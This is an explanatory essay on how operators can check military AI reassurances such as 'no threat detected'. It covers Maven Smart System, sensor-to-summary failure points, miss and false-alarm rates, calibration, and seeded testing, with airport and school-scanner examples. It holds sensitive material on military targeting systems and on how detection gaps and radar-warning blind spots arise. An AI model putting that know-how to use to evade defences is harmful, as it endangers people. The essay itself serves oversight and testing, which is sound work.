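# Can human operators verify an AI system's reassurances about targets and threats?

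## What a system claims when it reports "clear"

Armed forces and security agencies use artificial intelligence to sort through more images, intercepts and documents than their staff could read. Much of this software is decision-support systems, which rank, recommend or summarise for a human who makes the formal decision. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) list three jobs for such a tool: flagging what is there, forecasting what will happen next, and recommending an action. Much of the output is reassurance, meaning a report that there is no danger, or no fact that would rule out an action. The operator, who receives the report and must decide whether to act on it, usually has no direct view of the place in question.

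Suppose a convoy halts short of a bridge, and the commander's screen shows "No threat detected" next to the bridge. This is a clear report, the most common kind of reassurance, and four different situations could have produced it. A drone may have flown over ten minutes ago, and the software found nothing in its pictures. The drone may have flown over with an ordinary camera, which could not show the mine under the road surface. Nobody may have looked today, and the software took the bridge's status from a survey three weeks old. Or the video link may have dropped, so the software received no pictures, detected no threats, and the screen showed the usual message.

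The fresh pictures are evidence, but they are only as reliable as the software that interpreted them. The camera over the buried mine provides some evidence about men with rifles but none about mines. The old survey shows the bridge as it was three weeks ago, and the dropped link gives the commander no information at all. The screen looks the same in all four cases. Distrusting every clear report doesn't solve the problem, because a convoy that refuses to cross a safe bridge sits on an open road, where it is an easy target.

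### Targets, threats and the system itself

Reassurance about a target takes the form "military objective, no civilians present". It is easy to overlook because a target recommendation looks like a positive finding, while the negative claims it depends on may not appear on the screen: the building is not a school, no family has moved in, nothing has changed since the last image. A protected building can stand right beside a military one, as at Minab in Iran, where a strike hit an elementary school next to a naval base. Blanchard and Bruun call the risk from decision support indirect because a false identification does no harm until a human acts on it. An operator's check can still prevent the harm in that interval, which does not exist with an autonomous weapon.

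A false reassurance about a threat ("nothing is tracking us", "the route is free of mines") endangers the operator's own side, and an enemy tries to cause such errors with camouflage, silence and decoys. Operators discover some of these errors when a mine goes off. They never discover others, for example when a hidden gunner holds fire and the convoy drives on believing the report.

Status reports concern the system's own condition or work, such as "all sensors working" or "review complete". The other two kinds of report depend on them, since a clear report from a failed camera is worthless. An operator can't check a status report by looking at the bridge again. That takes a log, a test signal or some other trace that the system's faults could not have altered. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), the US military now also uses its main AI platform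 for force readiness and supply data, so a status report may now concern a whole unit and not just one camera.

### From the sensor to the written summary

There are several steps between the bridge and the sentence on the screen, and a false "clear" can start at any of them. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by Airwars, an organisation that tracks civilian harm in war, shows many of these steps in a strike on a disused community centre. The strike is fictional, though Airwars says advanced militaries use the technology in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. Airwars is a critic of the technology and wrote the story to show its weaknesses, so the story illustrates how errors arise but not how often they occur.

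The chain begins with a sensor, which turns some part of the world into data. The sensor can miss a threat because it is broken, pointed the wrong way, blocked by cloud, or the wrong kind for that threat. These failures are the hardest to fix because no later step can recover what the sensor didn't register.

Next, detection software marks whatever in the data deserves attention. Its designers must set a threshold. A high threshold lets faint threats pass unmarked, while a low one causes the software to flag harmless objects such as delivery vans. In the Airwars story, algorithms compare satellite images and flag twelve sites of unusual activity in a month. Analysts then examine those twelve sites, but nobody examines the places the algorithms passed over. This is a large part of the problem with clear reports, because the analysts have no flag to review when the software misses a threat.

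Classification labels the object that the detector marked. If a missile launcher is labelled as a lorry, the system falsely reports "clear" even though the detector found the launcher. The opposite mistake is also possible. In the story, software labels four people loading trucks "military-aged males" based on their size and gait, and after that the possibility that they are civilians gets almost no consideration.

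A database lookup then connects the object to what somebody has recorded about it. The fictional system matches a phone to a 30-year-old man through telecoms registration data, which shows who registered the SIM card but not who is carrying the phone. Records also go out of date and have gaps. If a search for protected buildings at some coordinates returns nothing, either there is no school there or nobody entered it in the database.

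Fusion merges the results from several sources into one picture. This can help, since radar works through cloud that blocks a camera's view. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial example, MetaConstellation, from the data company Palantir. It combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media posts, and by Palantir's account it notifies users when the data satisfy rules the users defined. No notification means that no rule was satisfied. If no rule covers a threat, users receive no notification, just as they would if there were no threat. Fusion can also hide the loss of a source, because the merged map may look as complete as before when one feed drops out.

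The last step is the written summary, which large language models (AI that produces text) increasingly write. Suppose the earlier steps yielded "no vehicles detected in the 60 per cent of the area free of cloud". A summary that shortens this to "no vehicles detected" turns a true statement into a misleading one. Wood and colleagues remark that vendors advertise language models for clear and concise briefings, but a concise briefing is more likely to drop the caveat. This step also includes translation. The analyst in the Airwars story sees an intercepted text rendered as "launching soon", does not speak the dialect and cannot reach the duty translator. The phrase triggers an emergency protocol. With three minutes to review a file that rates the man seven out of ten for membership of the enemy force, the analyst skips part of the evidence and confirms the rating.

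Wood and colleagues conclude from this variety of parts that a criticism of one kind of system often doesn't apply to another, so people should name the system they mean instead of talking about "AI" in general. The same applies to the operator. "Can I trust the AI?" combines six questions, and a good answer about the image classifier doesn't show whether the database is up to date.

### Misses, false alarms, coverage and ground truth

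We can quantify these claims with four terms. In a hypothetical example, a system inspects 2,000 sites, of which 100 hold a threat and 1,900 are harmless.

The miss rate is the share of real threats that the system fails to flag. If it flags 90 of the 100 threats and misses 10, its miss rate is 10 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless sites that it flags. If it flags 95 of the 1,900 harmless sites, its false-alarm rate is 5 per cent. That is the lower rate, but it produces more errors because there are far more harmless sites than threats. A team sent to all 185 flagged sites would find no threat at 95 of them, just over half. Teams that experience this every day may stop hurrying, or the designers may raise the threshold for flagging a site to reduce false alarms, which increases the miss rate.

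When a system assesses a target, a miss is a failure to report a fact that would disqualify the target. If the system recommends a building as a target and doesn't report the family inside, that is a miss, even though it looks from the outside like a wrong "yes".

Coverage means the kinds of threat, places and times that the sensor or database could have revealed. Suppose the sensor is a camera and 30 of 100 threats are underground. The system will miss all 30, however good its software is. If the developers tested it only on threats above ground, they may still accurately report a miss rate of 10 per cent for those threats. At that rate, the system would miss 7 of the 70 threats above ground as well as the 30 underground, for a total of 37.

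Ground truth is what was really there, established by means other than the system under check. All the numbers above depend on it, because somebody had to find the 10 threats that the system did not report before anyone could count them as misses. Ground truth is easy to establish in a test, since the testers know where they put the targets. It is harder to establish in the field, and it is scarcest at the sites reported clear, where it is most needed to check those reports, because commanders send people to look at flagged sites but have little reason to send anyone to dig up a field that the screen shows as clear.

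### Maven Smart System and Agent Network

The best-known system of this kind is Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to search drone video for objects that tired analysts might overlook. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. According to that account, the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has grown since. One interface covers nearly every step from sensor data to written summary. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around potential targets in live video, and people validate the labels. Users can select a target, compare the available aircraft or weapons,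 order the strike and watch its effects. A language model answers questions in ordinary English and looks for patterns across thousands of detections.

Use of Maven has spread fast. A senior Pentagon official told a conference in September 2026 that the system had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). NATO's version reached full operational capability on 22 June, according to the defence publisher Janes. An agreement that took effect on 1 October opened Maven to every command in the US Marine Corps, including the reserves. The Marines have also replaced their manual process for situation reports with a Maven application (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

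The performance figures officials publish for Maven cover speed and volume. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House subcommittee that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said AI is often more accurate than an analyst alone. The statement gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate, so the strike count doesn't show how many targets the system identified correctly. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour. That may be true, but the figures it cites cover targets, staff and multiples of speed, not errors.

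The software behind the screen also changes. When CSIS described Maven, its language-model layer had so far run on Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, and the military had reportedly used Claude through Maven in the Iran war. By then, a 2026 contract dispute had put that arrangement in doubt. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which requires vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic is contesting the designation in court, and CSIS found it unclear which model would replace Claude. Testers would have to measure any error rates again with the new model, even if the display stayed the same.

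In June 2026 the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, went further by announcing its Agent Network. The network consists of AI agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps and report on what they did. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders a set of options "within seconds". The network builds on technology from Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra. The department stresses that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously, and promises rigorous testing. But an agent that reduces a mass of intelligence to a few options also determines what commanders don't see. Leaving something out amounts to an unwritten "clear" report that it doesn't need their attention.

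### The duty to verify

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are military and not civilian. "Feasible" means, roughly, what is practically possible in the circumstances. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. Its military manual on the law of war also calls for feasible precautions, however.

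The duty to do everything feasible falls on people. How far they may rely on software to meet it is unsettled. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, can turn the human into a passive approver. The word "feasible" does set some limit on that reliance. If one click would show that the report "no civilians" rests on a three-week-old image, it is hard to argue that an operator who approved the strike without clicking did everything feasible. If the system offers no such quick check, whoever bought it is partly at fault.

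US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires reviews to ensure that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As a check on a system's reassurances, the rule is weaker than it sounds, because it concerns weapons and does not clearly cover a platform that only recommends targets. It also requires judgment rather than verification, and a commander can weigh a false report with great care and still be wrong. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses testified to Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control.

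The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, with annual reviews after that. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, dates the order to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September, so the "appropriate levels" wording may since have been superseded. The Pentagon has already revised its targeting doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes a revision approved in April 2026 without public disclosure. The revision warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, but it also envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Such a system could act on a "clear" report before any human had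 read it.

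## How much risk remains after a clear report

Anyone who acts on a clear report accepts some risk that a threat is there anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability with new evidence, gives that risk from three numbers: the share of all sites that hold a threat (the base rate, p), the miss rate (m) and the false-alarm rate (f).

Chance of a threat despite a clear report = (m × p) ÷ (m × p + (1 − f) × (1 − p))

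The part before the division sign is the share of all sites that both hold a threat and get a clear report. The part after it is the share of all sites that get a clear report, whether or not they hold a threat.

In the earlier example, 100 of the 2,000 sites are threats, so the risk at any one site is 5 per cent before the system checks it. At a miss rate of 10 per cent, the system wrongly reports 10 of the threats clear. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it correctly reports 1,805 of the 1,900 harmless sites clear. Ten of the 1,815 clear reports are therefore false, so the risk remaining after a clear report is 10 ÷ 1,815, or 0.55 per cent.

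The 10 per cent miss rate is the share of threats that the system wrongly reports as clear, while the 0.55 per cent is the share of clear reports that are false. The operator needs the second figure, but the two are easy to confuse. Someone who thinks a 10 per cent miss rate means that one clear report in ten is false will refuse to cross many safe bridges. An operator who rejected every clear report in this example would discard 1,805 correct ones to avoid 10 false ones.

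The risk adds up over many sites, though. If the missed threats are spread randomly among the sites reported clear, a convoy that passes 100 of those sites has a little over a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one threat.

### What raises the remaining risk

With 30 of the 100 threats underground, out of the camera's sight, the system misses 37 threats instead of 10. It now issues 1,842 clear reports, and the remaining risk is 2.0 per cent. That average hides a large difference between the two kinds of threat. For threats above ground, the clear report has cut the risk from 3.5 per cent to 0.4 per cent. For threats underground, the risk was 1.5 per cent before the flight and is 1.6 per cent after it. (It goes up slightly because the flagged sites have left the pool.)

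Leaving aside the underground threats, if 400 sites hold threats instead of 100, the system misses 40 of them and issues 1,560 clear reports, so the remaining risk is 2.6 per cent. An enemy can cause this overnight by laying more mines, without any change to the software.

| Case | Threats missed | Sites reported clear | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 1,815 | 0.55% |
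| False-alarm rate 10% instead of 5% | 10 | 1,720 | 0.58% |
| Miss rate 20% instead of 10% | 20 | 1,825 | 1.1% |
| 30% of threats invisible to the sensor | 37 | 1,842 | 2.0% |
| 400 threats instead of 100 | 40 | 1,560 | 2.6% |
| 400 threats, 30% of them invisible | 148 | 1,668 | 8.9% |

Doubling the miss rate doubles the risk at a site reported clear, while doubling the false-alarm rate hardly changes it. With twice the false-alarm rate, though, search teams go to another 95 harmless places. The last row is the most worrying because a new theatre of war may well bring more threats and unfamiliar threats together.

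Nobody in the field knows the base rate exactly, so odds are easier to work with than percentages. In the original example, a clear report divides the odds of a threat by 9.5 (0.95 ÷ 0.10), whatever the odds were before. Odds of 100 to 1,900 fall to 10 to 1,805. If intelligence suggests an even chance that this particular bridge is mined, the same clear report still leaves a risk of 9.5 per cent. If the sensor can't detect mines at all, the report divides the odds by about one, so the risk barely changes.

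### Warning receivers: a clear display with known gaps

The radar warning receiver on a military aircraft is the plainest example of limited coverage. It detects pulses from other radars and displays a symbol in the cockpit for each radar it recognises, so an empty display serves as a clear report. *Electromagnetic Support*, a U.S. Air Force Academy course text, describes how it works. Antennas, typically four, cover the directions around the aircraft. A receiver measures each pulse's frequency, width and time of arrival. A processor then sorts the pulses by emitter, calculates the interval between each emitter's pulses, and compares the result with a library of known radars. A sudden shortening of the interval suggests that a radar has switched from searching to tracking the aircraft.

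The first gap is in the receiver's library of known radar signals. Intelligence staff build it from signals they have collected, but armed forces reserve some radar modes for a serious war so that nobody can collect them. JED's *Testing Cognitive Radar Systems* (2022), an article sponsored by an equipment maker, points out that a fixed library has no entries for these reserve modes. The antennas may still pick up the pulses, but the processor cannot identify them. A receiver could therefore pass every peacetime test against known radars and still fail when a war starts. The article proposes using machine learning to work out a response to unfamiliar signals in real time. The system would then no longer depend on a fixed library, but testers would lose their list of what it covers.

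The second gap is larger, because the receiver detects only things that transmit. The Academy's text lists four ways to avoid detection. A radar can spread its energy too thinly for the receiver to pick up. A crew can keep its radar off until the last moment. A missile can home on heat or on an image, which requires no transmission. It can also fly its final stretch on satellite or inertial guidance without transmitting from its seeker. The text therefore calls a quiet display "an ambiguous report, not a safe sky". In one of its exercises, a radar switches from searching to tracking, and then its signal disappears. The correct answer is to treat the silence as a possible attack, because the enemy may now be using a guidance method that the receiver can't detect.

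Iran has such weapons. CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre on air power, describes an Iranian missile with a passive infrared seeker, fired from a system whose optical and infrared sensors detect aircraft out to 15 kilometres. Its crew can add an external radar for longer range, but a warning receiver could detect that radar. In March 2026 a US F-35 made an emergency landing after Iranian fire allegedly hit it. The weapon is unconfirmed, but NDTV's *F-35 Hit Over Iran?* explains why people suspected a passive system, which sends out no radio signal before impact. The F-35 has six infrared cameras that watch all around it. Older American fighters have no missile approach warning, according to TWZ's *USAF F-35 Makes Emergency Landing After Allegedly Being Hit by Iranian Fire*, so their pilots would not know about an infrared-guided attack until the missile struck, unless they saw the launch.

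The F-15EX is a newer case of the same gap. Its makers designed it to carry an optical missile warning system, but the US Air Force bought the jet without one. Trevithick (2026), in *F-15EX May Finally Get Missile Warning System*, reports that the service may now add it. Until it does, the jet's radar warning receiver will miss effectively all heat-seeking missiles, even when every component works. A sensor that works on a different principle closes part of the gap, provided the two do not fail together.

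### Why "accuracy" doesn't answer the operator's question

In the original example, the system is right at 1,895 of the 2,000 sites, flagging 90 threats and reporting 1,805 harmless sites clear. Its maker could honestly advertise it as 95 per cent accurate. But a program that reported every site clear without checking any would be right at 1,900 sites, which is slightly better, and it would miss every threat. The maker could also quote 90 per cent, the share of threats found, or 49 per cent, the share of flags that are correct. The operator at the bridge instead needs the chance that a site reported clear is a threat, which is 0.55 per cent.

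Two figures from Maven's history seem to clash in this way. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a report that, a week into combat trials, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. Kraus (2026), reviewing Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that more than half of Maven's detections in its early deployment in Somalia were wrong. Both could be true, because software that correctly labels 80 per cent of the vehicles in view can still produce more false detections than true ones if it also mistakes enough rocks for vehicles.

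Those false detections matter too, because they can lead operators to switch the system off, and a low miss rate is then no help. Manson explains in Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the early software assessed each frame of video separately, so it would detect an object in one frame and lose it in the next, which made the labels flicker. It also marked far too much, and the analysts soon stopped using it.

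"Accuracy" can also refer to position. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* cites errors of up to 50 metres in Maven's output in Ukraine. With an error that large, a system can recognise a launcher correctly but give the location of the house next door.

### The published figures for Maven

The best-known figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. As Military Times restated them in March 2026, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary on the DeepLearning.AI website, adds that the analysts worked with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and that Maven's training data came mostly from deserts.

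Neither account makes clear what "correctly" means. If 60 per cent is the share of real objects that the software found, it missed 40 per cent. In the 2,000-site example, with the false-alarm rate still at 5 per cent, a clear report would leave a risk of 2.2 per cent, against 0.9 per cent for the human analysts. In bad weather, at 30 per cent, a clear report would reduce the risk only slightly, from 5 per cent before anyone looked to 3.7 per cent. But if 60 per cent is the share of the software's labels that were right, the figure doesn't show how many objects it missed, and these calculations don't apply.

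Earlier results in Manson's 2026 book show the same dependence on surroundings. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of the book, models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of yellow dust. In Ukraine the algorithms had trouble with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. Long after its deployment there, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed.

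Retraining can close a gap of this kind. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how the US team in 2022 collected new satellite images, had the algorithms retrained overnight on the column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and began to find targets. But retraining takes a lot of work, and a single algorithm may need perhaps 10,000 labelled images, according to The Economist's review. Someone also has to notice the gap, which is easier when the system misses a tank column that everyone knows about than when it misses a hidden gun.

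The software can also outperform human analysts. Just before one drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. *Point, click, destroy* reports that when the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. This is a single incident, but the software could have corrected a human's false "clear" there.

The 2024 figures and the jungle results are now dated, and little has been published since. CSIS writes that Maven has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, and the Pentagon's AI chief claims that AI often beats a lone analyst, which would reverse the older comparison, but neither gives an error rate. Reports on AI aboard drones are less favourable. Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the US attack drones she had investigated, although the algorithms could sometimes recognise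 a Chinese destroyer. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times the same month that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He was describing experience at the front, not a controlled test, but his estimate at least addresses how many targets the system misses, which is what matters for a clear report. The Pentagon may hold better, classified figures for Maven. An operator should ask for them and should not use the 60 per cent figure as evidence for or against trusting a clear report.

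### Confidence scores and calibration

Many systems print a confidence score beside each result. The operator can read this score as the chance that the result is right only if the system is calibrated, meaning that reports given at 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. To check this, testers take, say, 1,000 reports scored at 90 per cent, compare each with the ground truth and count how many were right. If about 900 were right, the system is calibrated at that level. If only 700 were right, it is overconfident, and if 980 were right, it is underconfident, which also does harm because operators will hold back from reports they could have relied on.

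A well-calibrated system can still be useless. A program that printed "clear, 95 per cent" for all 2,000 sites would be perfectly calibrated, since 1,900 of them are harmless, but it wouldn't help anyone find the other 100.

Calibration can also fail without any change in the software. Suppose testers set the scores where 5 per cent of sites held threats, so that the typical clear report carries a score of 99.4 per cent. If the unit then moves to a district where 20 per cent of sites hold threats, only 97.4 per cent of clear reports will be right, but the screen will still show 99.4. About 26 in every thousand clear reports will be false, instead of about 6.

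Unfamiliar images can do far more damage. A recognition model computes its score from the same learned patterns as its answer, so when those patterns produce a wrong answer, the score is often wrong too. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require a minimum time for human decisions, argues that a targeting algorithm in a new environment will produce high-confidence errors that neither the operator nor the system can flag in real time. That claim is too broad, because designers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, but the US Air Force did encounter this problem in 2021.

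Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental target-recognition program, based on an account by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer. The program performed well in perfect conditions, using data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. It was then given data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time on this data, but its confidence score was 90 per cent. An operator who trusted that score would have expected 10 errors in every 100 identifications, when the actual number was perhaps 75.

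Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, but he did not conclude that the Air Force should give up on such tools. He was speaking about one experimental program, with no published sample size, so his account is evidence that a score can fail this badly, but not of how often that happens. Military Times later described the 25 per cent figure as accuracy "in real conditions", but the original article describes a test in which the sensor and the angle changed.

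More varied training data would help, but as Defense One notes, pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians, so developers increasingly train on artificial images. Testers can also recalibrate the scores for a new theatre, but they need cases from there with known ground truth, and the first units to arrive will have few or none.

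## Measuring how often the system misses

Calculating the remaining risk requires a miss rate, which ordinary use of a system rarely reveals. Testers can measure it with a seeded test, in which they plant known threats and count how many the system misses.

### Running a seeded test

The testers first list the threats that operators are likely to meet. For the convoy at the bridge, these might be mines under the road, mines on the verge, men with rifles and a launcher under netting. The list should come from intelligence about the enemy, because a list drawn from the developer's training data would cover only threats that the software was trained to recognise. It should also include threats that the sensor probably can't detect. Testers who leave out buried mines because a camera won't find them will understate the miss rate.

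A separate team then plants the threats and keeps a record that neither the developers nor the crew can see. Crews who know a test is under way look harder than usual, and developers who know can lower the flagging threshold for the day. The team also varies the light, weather, background, viewing angle and concealment. The Air Force program that failed with a new sensor and angle would have appeared to perform excellently in a test that kept both the same.

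The test also needs harmless sites, including some that resemble threats. Otherwise a system that flagged everything would get a perfect result.

Testers should count misses by checking what appears on the operator's screen, so that the count includes errors from every step between the sensor and the written summary. Logging which step failed also helps, because a better classifier won't fix a bad video link.

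Testers have to repeat the test after any change to the model, threshold, sensor or data feeds. Each repeat has to include some new threats, because developers will have tuned the software on the old ones. During a test on a live system, someone must have the record of planted threats and the authority to stop the response, or a real missile could be fired at a dummy launcher.

### Airport security as a working example

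Airports have run seeded tests for decades. One kind, threat image projection, uses software to insert a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener doesn't know which bags contain a projected image until the machine reveals it, after the screener has either flagged or missed it. Supervisors get many trials per screener at little cost, under ordinary working conditions. But the software adds the threat after the bag has been scanned, so the results measure only how well screeners read the image. A real bomb might barely show on the X-ray even if the projected one is plainly visible.

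In covert testing, a tester carries a dummy weapon or bomb through the checkpoint. This tests the machine, the screener and the search procedure together, but each trial takes a person and some planning, so few are run. The best-known results leaked in June 2015, when ABC News reported that US airport screeners had failed 67 of 70 covert tests by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. Even with only 70 trials, the miss rate was clearly high. If we treat the tests as a random sample, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 88 to 99 per cent. The tests weren't really random, since the testers chose what to carry and where to hide it, so the figure describes performance against people trying to get through, which is the relevant case for a military operator.

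Armed forces can copy both methods. To test the software and the analysts, they can insert a computer-generated launcher into live drone video hundreds of times. To test the camera as well as the software and analysts, they can place a physical dummy launcher on a training range a few dozen times. If the system finds nearly all the inserted launchers but only half of the physical ones, the cause is probably the camera or unrealistic inserted images.

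The share of test sites with planted threats also affects the miss rate, at least where humans review the output. In a 2005 experiment reported in *Nature*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search artificial baggage images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A test with a threat at every second site will therefore underestimate how often analysts miss threats when threats are rare.

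### How many trials a test needs

Suppose a system finds every threat in a test. Its miss rate could still be above zero, since a system that misses one threat in a hundred will often get through 50 without a mistake. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − m) multiplied by itself n times. By convention, testers rule out any miss rate that would have given such a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the 95 per cent upper bound:

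(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 100 planted threats and no misses, the miss rate could still be about 3 per cent. The exact formula gives these numbers of trials:

| To show a miss rate below | Planted threats needed if the system misses none | If it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
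| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Only trials with a threat present measure the miss rate. A test at 2,000 sites with threats at 100 of them provides 100 trials of the miss rate and 1,900 of the false-alarm rate.

Completing 299 trials without a miss would be valuable to the operator in the 2,000-site example. With a miss rate of 1 per cent, the system would miss one of the 100 threats and issue 1,806 clear reports. The remaining risk at a site reported clear would then be 0.06 per cent, a tenth of the original figure.

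Most systems do miss some threats, and the true miss rate could then be higher or lower than the estimate. If the 10 per cent miss rate in the example came from 10 misses in 100 trials, the upper bound is 16.4 per cent, and at that rate the remaining risk would be 0.9 per cent instead of 0.55. With 100 misses in 1,000 trials, the estimate is the same, but the upper bound is 11.7 per cent.

The trials have to be independent, and military tests are most likely to go wrong here. Suppose testers film 300 planted threats on ten flights, and the result depends mostly on how hazy the air was on each flight. The 300 trials then give little more information than ten would, and ten trials with no misses give an upper bound of 26 per cent on the miss rate. The bound also applies only to the mix of threats in the test. Showing a miss rate below 1 per cent for each of five threat types in each of four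 kinds of weather takes 299 trials per combination, or 5,980 in all. Few test budgets cover that many, so testers usually have to prioritise the combinations where a miss would do the most harm and accept looser bounds for the rest.

### Rare failures

The number of planted threats required soon becomes unmanageable. To support an advertised detection rate of 99.99 per cent, a supplier must show that the system detected almost 30,000 planted threats without a miss. Supporting a miss rate of one in a million would require about three million. At 1,000 a day, that test would take more than eight years, and the software would change many times before it ended.

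Two papers from 1993 analyzed this problem for safety-critical software. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini showed that a clean record alone proves little. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and nobody has other grounds for confidence in it, it has only about an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered the standard often quoted for critical aircraft functions, one failure in a billion hours. Running a program for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years with one copy, and more than 11 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. They also rejected the shortcut of having separate teams write several versions and multiplying the versions' small failure rates, because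 the versions may fail on the same inputs.

A developer can generate three million simulated launchers over a weekend, but the resulting bound on the miss rate applies only to simulated launchers. Showing that real launchers are equally easy to find still requires trials with real launchers.

Testing can still be useful. A convoy commander would welcome a proven miss rate below 1 per cent, and a serious test programme could run 299 good trials. The two papers matter when a supplier claims near-perfection or when a single miss would be catastrophic. Confidence then has to come partly from other sources, such as a simple design that engineers can analyse completely or a second sensor that works differently.

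### Weapons scanners in schools

AI failures are better documented publicly in civilian security than in the military, because schools buy AI weapons detectors and the failures end up in court and in the news. Evolv Express is a walk-through scanner that uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects people carry. Its makers marketed it as a faster and more accurate alternative to the metal detector.

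In November 2024 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, accused Evolv of making false claims about how well its scanner detects weapons and ignores harmless items. According to the complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and a student then used it to stab another. After school officials raised the sensitivity, the false-alarm rate rose to 50 per cent. In the 2,000-site example, that rate would send search teams to 950 harmless sites. Each of Evolv's claims might have been achievable at some setting, but according to the complaint, customers couldn't get reliable detection and few false alarms at the same time. Any quoted miss rate should therefore come with the false-alarm rate at the same setting.

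Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, summarises the complaint's account of a report by a university centre on stadium security, which Evolv had promoted as the work of a "fully independent third party". Evolv allegedly helped to design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report and sponsored lunches at its conferences. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* compares the 25-page report that Evolv released with a 52-page version that it withheld and that became public through a mistaken records release. In the longer version, the scanner detected most guns but missed two very small handguns and 42 per cent of knives, which students do bring to school.

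Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. It told NBC Chicago that the FTC had challenged its past marketing, not the core effectiveness of its products. The settlement, the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), let some schools cancel their contracts and prohibits Evolv from misrepresenting tests and their results. The scanners do find weapons. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) mentions a student's arrest in January 2025 after a loaded gun was found in his backpack.

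Baltimore's experience with the same product shows why a record of no weapons found can't replace a seeded test. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that the scanners in 27 city high schools process 14,000 entries each morning, and about 30 per cent trigger an alert. Nearly all of these roughly 4,200 daily alerts are for laptops, cans and similar items. The scanners found no weapons in the last full school year. School officials suggested that the scanners act as a deterrent, which may be right, but a scanner that missed every weapon would have produced the same record. Nobody knows how many weapons, if any, were among the 9,800 daily entries without an alert. A few dozen unannounced trials with a dummy knife would help to distinguish deterrence from missed weapons.

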